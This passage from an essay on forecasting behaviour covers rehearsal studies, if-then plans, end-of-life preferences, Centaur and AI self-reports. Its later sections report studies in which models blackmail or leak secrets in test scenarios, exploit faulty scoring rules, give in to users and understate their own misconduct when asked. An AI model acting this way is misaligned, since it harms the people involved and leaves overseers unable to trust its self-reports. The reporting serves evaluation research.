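Both programmes taught children to state the rule, and skills training also taught them to act it out. Neither was effective when the children found a gun and didn't know anyone was watching. The same children took all three tests, so differences between groups cannot explain why stating the rule correctly, or even acting it out correctly, did not carry over to the third test.

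In another study that year, *Teaching Safety Skills to Children to Prevent Gun Play*, Himle and colleagues used the unannounced test for teaching. If a child failed, the trainer came in and had the child practise the right response on the spot. This taught the safe response to children for whom ordinary practice had not been enough. So practice can change behaviour when it takes place in the situation where the behaviour is needed. The studies were small, though, and resisting curiosity, as these children had to, is different from what an employee faces when she fears for her job.

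Companies often train staff with the method that worked least well here. An employee can show that she knows the rule by passing an online course on reporting fraud, and that she knows how to make a report by acting one out with a friendly trainer, without ever facing a manager who wants her to stay quiet.

### If-then plans

Some purely verbal rehearsals do change behaviour. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people link a specific cue to a specific response in advance: "If I find a falsified invoice, then I will email it to the compliance office before I go home." He called this an implementation intention. When the cue appears, the person should recognise it quickly and start to act without deliberating again.

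The average effect of 0.65 standard deviations in Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) is near the top of the range in a much larger review. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome measured. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people were strongly motivated, and when people rehearsed them. Gollwitzer and Sheeran co-wrote both reviews, so independent trials are a useful check.

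Effects outside the laboratory are usually smaller. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) invited employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu vaccination at work, which raised the vaccination rate by about four percentage points. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, had gym members plan when they would exercise over the next two weeks and found no effect on their visits.

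A plan mainly helps people who might forget or put off something that nobody is trying to stop them from doing, such as getting vaccinated. There is much less evidence that it helps someone defy a superior. For that, a plan might need to use the pressure as its cue: "If my manager tells me to leave it alone, I will say that I have to pass it on." That at least prepares the clerk for the moment when she is most likely to give way.

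An interviewer who asks the clerk exactly what she would do, and has her repeat the plan, may make her more likely to follow it. A forecast based on that interview would then be less accurate for employees who were never interviewed.

### Choosing treatment before falling ill

Doctors often ask people to decide, while they are well, which treatments they would want if they became too ill to speak. The resulting advance directive is a forecast with serious consequences, because doctors may act on it when the patient can no longer correct it.

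People who are seriously ill can answer very differently from people who are not. In *Attitudes to Chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of treatment for three more months of life. Of the general public, 10% said they would, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The study compared different people, so it could not show that individuals had changed their minds.

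Ditto, Jacobson and colleagues (2006), in *Context Changes Choices*, interviewed the same older adults before a hospital stay, soon after it, and again some months later. Soon after the stay, the participants wanted less life-sustaining treatment than before. By the last interview, their wishes had returned almost to where they started. A forecaster with only the first and last interviews would have concluded that their preferences were stable, and would have missed the change when a decision was most likely.

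However, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked the same people more than once and found that most kept their preferences. Seriously ill people, who have a better idea of what they are choosing, were more consistent than healthy older adults. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

When a patient has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies in which patients answered hypothetical questions and their relatives or other surrogates separately predicted those answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

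As with digital twins, the result should be compared with a baseline. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, found that predicting that every patient would make the most common choice was at least as accurate as asking a relative.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings and past decisions to predict what she would choose. Such a model might well predict more accurately than relatives, who are right 68% of the time. But unless its training data included choices she made while seriously ill, it would predict what she would say while healthy about an illness she had never had.

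### What makes a rehearsal informative

A rehearsal is most useful when the person responds to the real pressure without knowing that it is a rehearsal. Acting out the response is not enough by itself, since the children who did so in front of an adult still failed when they were alone. Real consequences are not enough either if the pressure is of a different kind, as in the dictator game.

By this standard, a company could learn most about the clerk by planting a falsified invoice in her accounts and having her manager ask her to overlook it. But this would deceive her, and once she found out, she might treat the next real fraud as another test. If the company corrected her on the spot, as Himle's trainers corrected the children, she would probably become more likely to report the next case, so the original result would no longer describe her.

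Most forecasters can't stage such a scene, but they can make a hypothetical one more informative by naming the people involved, saying what she stands to lose, and phrasing the manager's request as he probably would. They can ask how frightened she would be and whether a colleague would support her. They can also ask whether a superior has ever told her to ignore something she thought was wrong, and what she did. She may remember behaving better than she did, but she would be describing a decision she made under pressure.

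## Forecasting from past choices instead of statements

A forecaster can ask the clerk about a choice she has already made, such as what she did if a superior ever told her to ignore something wrong. The forecaster could go further by ignoring her opinions altogether and checking the company's files to see which odd invoices she queried last year. An experimenter could also give her a series of choices with money at stake.

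A person's past choices reflect the fear, laziness and second thoughts that she leaves out when she predicts her own conduct, but they cover only the options she had at the time. Her statements can cover anything, including situations she has never been in. A forecaster who has only an hour with her has to decide whether to spend it collecting statements or past choices.

### An experiment that compared the two

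Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. In some pairs, one lottery was plainly better. Other pairs had lotteries close in value or tested for known inconsistencies in how people treat risk.

Each participant then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries on their behalf. They could look back at their 13 choices and had to spend at least a minute writing. They then chose one lottery from each of 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions. The bonus came from one lottery, drawn at random from the participant's own new choices or from those an agent had made for them, so vague instructions could cost them money.

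The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the participant's 13 choices and another received the instructions.

| What the forecast used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two of the easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
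| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between 71% for the instructions and 74% for the choices is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. On a skill score where the 65% baseline is 0 and perfect prediction is 1, the instructions score 0.17 and the choices 0.26, so the choices improved on the baseline by about 50% more than the instructions did. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs or the tests for inconsistency.

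Claude's instructions did almost as well as the choices they were based on, so language itself wasn't the obstacle. Participants saw the same choices but wrote much less, an average of 239 characters compared with Claude's 1,546. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, however, its instructions predicted 71% of choices, no better than the participants' own.

The choices were the better source for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Much of the difference depended on how consistently people treated risk. For example, someone may prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, which shouldn't change the preference according to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risk. Among participants who showed no such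 inconsistencies, the two sources did about equally well. For each inconsistency, up to a maximum of four, accuracy was lower by 4.1 percentage points for the instructions and 2.6 points for the choices. Perhaps people with complicated preferences can act on them without being able to describe them.

Participants were poor at judging whether their instructions or their past choices would serve them better. Before the new lotteries, they had to decide which one an agent should use for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which isn't reliably better than chance. Those who picked their instructions expected them to do better, but on average their past choices did.

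A forecaster might prefer to give a model both the instructions and the past choices, but the model then has to weigh one against the other. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

This test favoured past choices because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones and participants chose between them in the same half-hour session. Thirteen lottery choices would be of little use for predicting whether the clerk reports fraud, because past choices, like statements, have to closely match the action they are used to predict.

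### Habits and job interviews

In *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (1998), Ouellette and Wood pooled earlier studies and found that past behaviour was a stronger predictor than intentions for things people do often and in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt. Intentions predicted better when people did something rarely or in settings that vary. The explanation is that repetition makes an act automatic, so the usual setting triggers it without a new decision, whereas people have to decide again if the setting changes.

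In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005), Wood, Tam and Witt followed students who moved to a new university. Habits such as exercising and reading a newspaper survived the move when their setting stayed similar. When the setting changed, students' behavior depended more on their intentions.

The clerk's record of approving routine invoices is probably an excellent guide to how she will treat the next routine invoice, but it is much less useful for predicting how she will treat a falsified one, which would interrupt the routine.

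Employers face the same choice between statements and past conduct when they interview applicants. They can ask a situational question, such as what the applicant would do if a colleague kept missing deadlines, or a past-behaviour question, such as what the applicant did when this happened. Taylor and Small (2002), in *Asking Applicants What They Would Do Versus What They Did Do*, pooled studies that compared interview scores with ratings of job performance. When interviewers scored answers against written examples of good and bad ones, the average correlation was 0.63 for past-behaviour questions and 0.47 for situational ones. Both figures are corrected for imperfect measurement, so actual interviews predict performance less well than these figures suggest.

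The difference favours questions about past behaviour, but it comes largely from comparing separate studies, whose jobs and applicants may have differed. An answer about the past is still a statement, and a school leaver may have no relevant experience to describe. Everyone can answer situational questions, and 0.47 is still useful for prediction.

### Models trained on recorded choices

A language model can also learn from other people's choices before it sees any of the target person's. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains plain-text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which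 one the participant picked each time and what it paid. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' choices, not the surrounding text.

Centaur forecasts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and everything the person has done in it so far. The researchers scored it by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower scores are better. On participants who were not in its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the unmodified Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

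Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama on tasks outside its training data. One task changed only the story of a training task, from spaceships to magic carpets. Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 60%, compared with Llama's 53%. In a gambling game with three options, where the closest training examples had two, the probabilities were 66% for Centaur and 54% for Llama. On logic problems, a subject the researchers had kept out of the training data, they were 19% and 15%.

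Researchers disagree about how much of the situation Centaur takes into account. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) deleted the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. It did best with the original text, so the instructions did affect its predictions, but much of its success evidently came from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Those patterns are real, and a forecaster may use them, but they don't help predict a first decision, when there are no earlier choices.

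A model can also predict each next choice well without capturing why people change course. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines that swap their odds halfway through a game. Suppose a player sticks with the better machine for 50 rounds, notices the swap a few rounds later, and moves to the other machine for good. A rule that always predicts "same as last time" will be wrong only once. But if the rule is used to generate the choices, instead of predicting the player's, it will never switch machines.

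When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play on its own, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Unmodified Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more like a learner. In another gambling task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz's team had run the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. The teams measured different things, and a model can earn about as much as people in total while behaving differently from round to round.

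Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and sceptics cited by Science (2025) point out that it can recall far more digits than a person can. A forecaster can accept the first objection, since a forecast only needs to be accurate. The second is more serious because it shows that Centaur can depart from human behaviour when a task goes beyond what people can do.

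### Assistants are worse models of people

Most digital twins run on models that developers have trained to be helpful assistants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how that training affects predictions of people. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, and used it to compare assistants with their base models, which had only learned to continue text.

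The base model predicted people better than its assistant-trained version in almost every comparison. The average loss in accuracy from assistant training was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But the loss has grown with each generation of the Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. This fits with simulated people being hyper-rational, since developers reward models for correct answers and people often give incorrect ones.

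Further training on the right data can also help. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not trained on. All the models in these comparisons are freely downloadable, so the size of the loss in the leading commercial assistants is unknown.

Binz and colleagues also added personal details to the prompt, such as the participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This changed the accuracy of individual predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations, in either direction. The details may have added little partly because the transcript already contained the participant's earlier choices in the same task. Even the long interviews that Park and colleagues used to build their twins didn't help predict choices in economic games.

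### Predicting the next click

Online shops hold some of the largest records of what people choose outside interviews. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions from 3,526 customers who had agreed to have their clicks recorded. A model saw the current page and everything the customer had done so far in the session, then predicted the next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the exact button or search words.

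The best model without special training, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. A much smaller model fine-tuned on other sessions reached 17.26%. Newer models have done better on a different shopping dataset, OPeRA. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly predicted 25.69% of 985 actions by 15 shoppers when it used a profile inferred by the researchers' method. It did worse with the shoppers' actual profiles. This is slight further evidence for inferring what people are like over relying on a description, though 15 shoppers is a very small sample.

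These scores are low partly because a shopper's exact next action is hard to predict. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) points out that real browsing includes many accidents, such as scrolling too far and then scrolling back. A customer may also have several equally sensible next steps, and exact matching counts all but one of them as wrong. For this reason, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, score simulated shoppers in two ways. In replay, the simulator predicts each next action from the real customer's history. In rollout, it shops by itself until it leaves, and the researchers compare its whole sessions with real ones, for example by how often it clicks and whether it buys. A shop testing a new page layout needs realistic sessions overall and can tolerate many wrong predictions of individual clicks.

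The prompted models in Lu and colleagues' study would have failed that kind of test too, because they bought too much. Real customers searched repeatedly, correcting "disney gift" to "disney gift card", while the models tended to accept the first results and go to checkout. Lu and colleagues suspect the models learned this from developers' tests, which reward completing a purchase.

About 14% of the sessions ended in a purchase, and the models predicted these poorly. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1, the best model without fine-tuning, scored 20%, and the best fine-tuned models scored about 34%. If the test sessions had the same 14% purchase rate, predicting a purchase every time would have scored about 24%, higher than DeepSeek-R1.

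### Thousands of facts about each family

More data about each person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Fragile Families study followed several thousand American children born in large cities around 2000 and interviewed their families repeatedly as they grew up. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, describes a contest to predict outcomes from the study's data. The 160 teams of researchers received nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also received outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for others. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, eviction, and whether a parent had lost a job.

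The researchers scored the predictions with R², a measure based on squared errors that is 0 for predicting the average outcome for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if a team had predicted the average for everyone. A simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods but tended to fail on the same families, which suggests that the information needed for better predictions was not in the data, or that no method could find it with so few cases.

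The teams' results show how quickly predictability can fall as forecasts reach further ahead. Centaur predicts a choice made seconds after the last one, in a game with fixed rules, while the teams had to predict outcomes six years ahead, with illnesses, moves and new teachers in between. The results don't test choices against statements, because much of the record consisted of answers to questions, and an eviction or a layoff depends on a landlord or an employer as well as the family.

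### When past choices mislead

Past choices predict future ones well when their causes are still in place, but a forecaster often can't tell whether they are. The clearest danger is a change in incentives. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adjust to the policy. If a clerk has always raised queries under a manager who thanked her for them, her record may be of little use in predicting what she will do under one who punishes them.

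It therefore helps to record both each choice and what followed it. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which a travel agent repeatedly shows a player one review of a hotel, and the player decides whether to accept the offer. A glowing review affects a player differently if the agent has misled them before. The researchers trained prediction models on games played by language models. The prediction models were noticeably worse at predicting people when the simulated players could see only the last one or two rounds. In the clerk's case, it would help to know what happened the last time she complained.

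Past choices can sometimes predict what people will do in new situations. Before the San Francisco area opened its BART rail system in the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden studied how commuters there weighed time, cost and convenience when choosing between cars and buses. From those choices his team predicted that 6.3% would use BART, and 6.2% did, while the official forecast had been 15%. The method worked because a train journey is a new combination of things commuters had already weighed against each other. If the clerk has never had to choose between her job and her conscience, her past choices don't show how she would weigh them, and what she says about it may be the best evidence available.

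Rare actions leave the least to work with. A simple way to combine a person's record with the group's is

P(act) = (k + m × g) ÷ (n + m),

where she acted on k of n similar occasions, g is the base rate in the group, and m sets how many occasions the base rate is worth. The more alike people are, the larger m should be. Take the reporting rate of 42% from Oelrich's study and suppose that m is 4. If the clerk has reported all three frauds she has come across, the forecast is (3 + 1.68) ÷ 7, or 67%. If she reported none of the three, it is 24%. But most employees have never come across one, so k and n are both zero and the formula returns 42% for all of them. Her "yes" in an interview, worth about ten points on the earlier estimate, would then tell a forecaster more than her record of past reports.

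## Asking an AI model what it would do

Suppose the company decides to give the clerk's work to a language model. Before connecting the model to the accounts, a manager could ask it, "If you found a falsified invoice and someone told you to leave it alone, would you report it?" The model's answer is a self-report. It is the easiest forecast to get, since it takes only one prompt, and it can cover situations that nobody has set up as a test.

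People tend to flatter themselves when they predict their own conduct, and a language model may do the same. Its training text also contains a great deal about how AI assistants behave, so it can give a sensible answer without knowing anything about itself. If it says it would report fraud and then does, its prediction may have been right only because most AI models would report it. A test of self-knowledge therefore needs to compare the model's prediction with one made without information about that particular model, just as a test of digital twins needs to compare their answers with the group's average answer.

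### Ways of putting the question

The manager must first decide how much to show the model. She could describe the situation in general terms, such as "You keep a company's accounts and come across signs of fraud." Or she could paste in the exact emails and invoices that the model will face in a later test. Including these documents makes her question clearer, but she can do this only for situations she has already worked out in detail.

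She also has to choose the form of the answer. She can ask for a rate, such as how many times out of 100 the model would report the fraud. Or she can describe two situations, one with a friendly manager and one with a threatening manager, and ask in which the model would be more likely to report it. The comparison doesn't give her a rate, but it may be useful if the model would answer "100" when asked about each situation separately.

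A researcher can ask a model what "you" would do and then what "a capable AI agent" would do, keeping everything else the same. If both answers predict the model's behaviour equally well, the model was probably describing AI assistants in general rather than itself.

### How well self-reports predict behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' answers to these forms of the question with what the models did. The nine tests covered factual knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to a user who disagrees, exploiting a faulty scoring rule, and several kinds of misconduct under pressure. They tested twelve models from six companies, counting three twice because they ran those with and without step-by-step reasoning.

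Each test has several conditions, such as academic subjects or types of pressure, and a model's behaviour varies between them. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, then used fifteen methods to predict those rates. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and tests. The score reflects how well a method predicts which conditions will show more of a behaviour, so a method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

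| What the prediction used | Correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description, asking about "you" | 0.04 |
| A description, asking about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of two situations, asking in which "you" would be more likely to act | 0.22 |
| The model's own measured record, asking about "you" | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, asking about "you" | 0.24 |
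| The exact test items, asking about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, averaging other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Self-reports were almost useless when the models saw only a description. Showing them the exact items raised the correlation to 0.24, which still accounts for only about 6% of the variation between conditions. The models did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general, with a correlation of 0.28, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

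Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Part of that advantage may come from averaging the other models' answers, which cancels the quirks of individual answers, so Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. If the answers reflected self-knowledge, the gap should have been much larger.

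Giving a model its own record didn't produce self-knowledge either, since other models could use the record at least as well. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the models under test, predicted those models' behavior from their records better than they did themselves. In a separate check, six models read one another's records as well as their own, and they predicted themselves no better (0.24) than they predicted the others (0.25).

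These weak results would mean little if all AI models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was from the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, r, and the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow, c:

individual share = 1 − (r ÷ c)².

The individual share was only about 4% on factual knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% on a test where the model plays an airline's customer service agent and a user presses it to break the airline's rules. Self-knowledge should have been easiest to detect on this test, because other models' behaviour didn't help predict a model's own (correlation −0.09). But self-reports correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 when based on a description and 0.11 when based on the exact items. This test alone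 can't rule out self-knowledge, because it had only seven conditions and the models saw only the start of what would become a long conversation.

The study found little sign that larger models are better at this. On the four tests where the comparison was possible, self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than those from smaller models. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to 0.17, so larger models may still be modestly better.

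Blandfort and Pawar also had to leave out cases where a model behaved the same way in every condition, because a correlation across conditions can't be calculated for them. In one set of simulated scenarios, where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action, so a self-report of 0% would have been correct. But models that did take it also mostly predicted 0% for themselves, even when shown the whole scenario, and on average they understated their rate by 33 percentage points. If well-behaved and badly behaved models give the same answer, the company can't use it to tell which kind it has.

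### One question about giving in

Blandfort and Pawar predicted how often a model would give in to a user who disagreed with its answers. They made predictions for 23 of the 57 academic subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. In the test, the model answers 20 questions in a subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons.

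For a self-report, the researchers described this exchange to the model, named the subject, and asked in how many of 100 such situations it would switch to the user's answer. Llama-3.3-70B, one of Meta's models, answered 0 for every subject, so its self-report scored zero. For the exact-item version, they showed the model each question with the user's objection, asked how likely it was to give in, and averaged the replies for each subject. These predictions correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.20. The other models' average switching rates, which were obtained without asking Llama anything, correlated with it at 0.37.

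When asked what it would do, a model tended to state a policy ("I would not") and give a rate of exactly 0. The same model estimated a frequency when asked about AI assistants in general, sometimes reasoning that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of self-reports based on a description were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general.

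This made self-reports flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves a rate 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves a rate 7 points higher.

Asking about AI agents in general corrected this bias on average, but individual predictions were still far off. With only a description, these predictions missed the measured rate by an average of 27 points, compared with 25 for self-reports, so a company that needs an actual rate can't rely on either. For exploiting a faulty scoring rule, self-reports were only 2 points too low, while predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

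Explaining the test more fully made some denials firmer. On the scoring-rule test, a model could earn points by choosing an option it believed was wrong. Given only a general description, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would do so 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to 0% when the prompt stated that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

Survey researchers have ways of getting people to admit to embarrassing behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar tried several on the models. In one, the model read a list of behaviours and said only how many of them it would do, so it never had to admit to a specific one. The resulting predictions did not correlate with behaviour. Asking in slang, and adding that models do this all the time, produced a correlation of about 0.47 on one test, but only for Llama 4 Maverick. The manager would probably learn more about the bookkeeping model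 by finding out how similar models behaved in the same situation.

### Single answers and general tendencies

There is better evidence that models can predict a single answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, then trained other models to predict the same properties from the same data. The original models still predicted themselves better than the other models did. Since both had seen the same examples, Binder and colleagues concluded that a model can have some access to its own behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

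*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. The models needed special training before they showed strong signs of this ability, so the result may not apply to models in normal use. Any two models also differ in what they have learned and how they learn, so a model may predict its own answers better than another model can for reasons other than introspection.

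The same paper describes an experiment in which Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models could then describe the habit, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". General knowledge of AI assistants is unlikely to make a model say that about itself. So models can report at least some of their tendencies, although this was a strong habit they had just learned in training. Blandfort and Pawar asked for more detail, about the situations in which a tendency shows more.

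Predicting a single answer is different from predicting a tendency. Suppose the manager shows the bookkeeping model one email about an invoice and asks what the second word of its reply would be. The model can work this out by doing much of what it would do to write the reply. If she asks how often it would report fraud across a hundred different cases, it would have to imagine a fair sample of cases, decide what it would do in each, and count.

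Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on four models to test whether learning to predict single answers also makes a model better at reporting its tendencies. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting its single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, where always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. On a scale where that guess scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, its skill rose from 0.05 to 0.54. But the correlation between its self-reports and its measured tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also got much better at predicting single answers but little or no better at reporting their tendencies.

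They suggest an explanation, which they haven't tested. When a model reads a prompt, it already computes much of the answer, so training only has to teach it to report what it has computed. But no single prompt makes it compute how often it acts in a certain way across many situations. Training can only make it memorise that frequency, which won't help with other behaviours.

A developer could still teach the model facts about itself by training it on its own record. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using a large set of yes-or-no questions about behaviour. In some questions "yes" meant showing the behaviour, and in others "no" did. The researchers used each model's answers to calculate how much more readily it endorsed a behaviour when that meant saying "yes". They then trained the model to state its own rates of saying "yes" and tested it on types of behaviour it had not seen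 in training.

All four models got better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that determine how a model acts, so the record used for training describes the model's old behaviour. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. A developer could measure the model again, retrain it on the new record, and repeat until its behaviour stopped changing. Google's Gemma-4-31B changed so little that one round was nearly enough. Training doesn't always leave a model's predictions closer to its old behaviour. Llama changed the most, but in the study's figures its predictions fit its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

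The gains were also narrow. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the training also made Gemma more typical, which raised the correlation between its behaviour and that of other models by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be self-knowledge. None of the four models improved consistently across the other tests.

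### What models prefer and how they behave

A researcher can ask a model what it prefers, rather than asking for a forecast, and use the answers to predict what it will do. The usual method is to describe two outcomes, ask which is better, and repeat this for many pairs. If the answers are consistent, the researcher can place all the outcomes on a single scale. These are stated preferences, because the model's answers have no consequences.

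In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate a model to work harder. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. For each model and each of four kinds of outcome, they fitted a scale on which the model was more likely to choose the higher of two outcomes when the gap between them was larger. The scales predicted choices not used to fit them with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so by that measure the models had very clear preferences.

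The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model in each prompt that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own scale in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

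The models could have written better. When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and urged the model to do well, the text won 76.8% of the time against one written without that encouragement, though some of this may reflect the judges' preference for longer texts, since the encouraged models wrote more. The promised outcome could also affect the writing. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' text won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no sponsor. Perhaps the models responded to the clear difference between harmful and harmless, while the difference between saving lives in one country and in another was too slight to matter. Either way, knowing a model's preferences between countries almost perfectly would not have helped a forecaster predict how well it would write.

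Stated preferences can predict other kinds of conduct. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, studied this in *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of matching the statement to the action would explain this pattern. Preferring one charity to another and advising someone which charity to support involve almost the same choice. A preference for a charity has little to do with the quality of an essay unless the model treats the essay as a way of helping the charity. If so, asking the bookkeeping model whether it prefers honest companies to dishonest ones might help predict which of two suppliers it would recommend, but would help little in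 predicting how carefully it checks invoices.

Models also have trouble describing the priorities behind their own decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. Leaving deferral aside, a model that wants to minimise expected harm should diagnose the condition when its probability p satisfies

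p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

Suppose a model says that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose the condition whenever the probability is above 10%. If it does so only above 25%, it is treating a missed case as three times as bad. Yamin and colleagues estimated this implied ratio from each model's decisions and compared it with the ratio the model stated. All the models they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, struggled to describe the trade-offs they were making. The implied ratios fit their later decisions substantially better than the stated ones did. A hospital would therefore predict such a model's diagnoses better from its past decisions than from its explanation of its priorities.

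### When a model may answer "it depends"

How much models' choices differ from the values they state depends partly on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time. They also gave the models descriptions of 3,000 dilemmas in which two courses of action served different values. They ranked the 16 values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

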